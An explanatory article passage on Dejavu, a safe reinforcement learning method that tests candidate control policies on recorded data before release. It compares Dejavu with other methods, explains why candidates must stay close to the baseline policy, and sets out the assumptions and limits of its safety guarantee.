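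Dejavu kept its safety guarantee in all three tasks and earned more reward than the other two safe methods. One of these, SPiDR, releases policies without testing them. The main comparison counts SPiDR as using no target-system data, but this omits the trials on the target system in which the researchers tuned its penalty. The other safe method, an earlier one that also tests candidate policies on recorded data, hardly improved on its initial policy. Constrained policy optimization, which learns directly on the target system, earned the highest reward but often released unsafe policies.

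Twenty runs are too few to confirm a 10% limit, since even 20 runs without a violation are compatible with a true violation rate of up to 14% (at 95% confidence). The results do show that useful candidates can pass the test, which they rarely could with the earlier method. Most of the simulator's errors were wrong parameters, and the missing delay in PointGoal was the only clear case of missing physics.

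### Why candidates have to stay close to the baseline policy

Suppose that at each step of a run, the candidate policy is 1.05 times as likely as the baseline policy to take the recorded action. After 100 steps, the run's weight is $1.05^{100}$, or about 130, so it counts as much as 130 runs with a weight of 1 and can dominate the estimate. If the ratio is 0.95, the weight falls to about 0.006 and the run contributes almost nothing.

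In practice, ratios above and below 1 partly cancel, but not enough over a long run. If a policy's actions are normally distributed and a candidate policy shifts the mean action by a fraction $\delta$ of the standard deviation at every step, the logarithm of the weight after $H$ steps has a standard deviation of $\delta\sqrt H$. For $H=1000$, a shift of 1.6% gives a standard deviation of 0.5, which is manageable. A shift of 10% gives 3.2, and a typical run then has a weight below 0.01.

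Dejavu therefore penalises candidates during training for differing from the baseline policy. A large improvement has to happen in small steps, each with its own test and data. This suits a warehouse robot that does thousands of similar short runs a day far better than a car meant to learn an entirely new way of driving.

### What the guarantee assumes

The proof requires a known upper limit on the weights. Dejavu enforces one by cutting off any weight above 2.72, but this makes the estimated cost too low, which could make an unsafe policy look safe. The share of the total weight left after the cutoff was 0.80 in HalfCheetahVelocity, 0.92 in PointGoal and 0.98 in IcyLake, so the assumption held only approximately. If the same share of weight were lost at every step, the estimated cost could be too low by up to 20, 8 and 1.3 respectively, compared with cost limits of 5, 8 and 1.4. The actual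 error was probably much smaller, because the loss builds up late in a run, where discounting reduces its effect, and because most steps incur no cost. Still, the theorem doesn't strictly cover these experiments, and the evidence that the released policies were safe comes from testing them afterwards.

The team also needs a safe policy to start with. If this policy comes from a method such as SPiDR, the team has to verify its cost by running it on the target system before anyone has shown it to be safe.

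The team also must not use the current baseline policy's data, or the results of tests on that data, to train or choose a candidate, because the candidate could then fit noise in the data used to test it. This restriction conflicts with methods that correct a prior model with the latest real data. A team can still correct its model with data from earlier baseline policies, so it can alternate between correcting the model and testing candidates.

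Dejavu's test requires the target system to stay the same, and the runs to be independent and start from the same range of situations. A test on summer data therefore doesn't cover a car's first winter. Tangri and Calliess name continuously operating systems and changing dynamics as open problems. SOOPER also assumes fixed dynamics, but it keeps learning on the target system and can hand control back to its baseline policy during a run, whereas Dejavu's test ends before the candidate policy takes control.

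The bound covers only the average cost across runs, so a policy that passes may still have an occasional serious accident. If that is unacceptable, the policy also needs a stricter cost limit or a safety filter.
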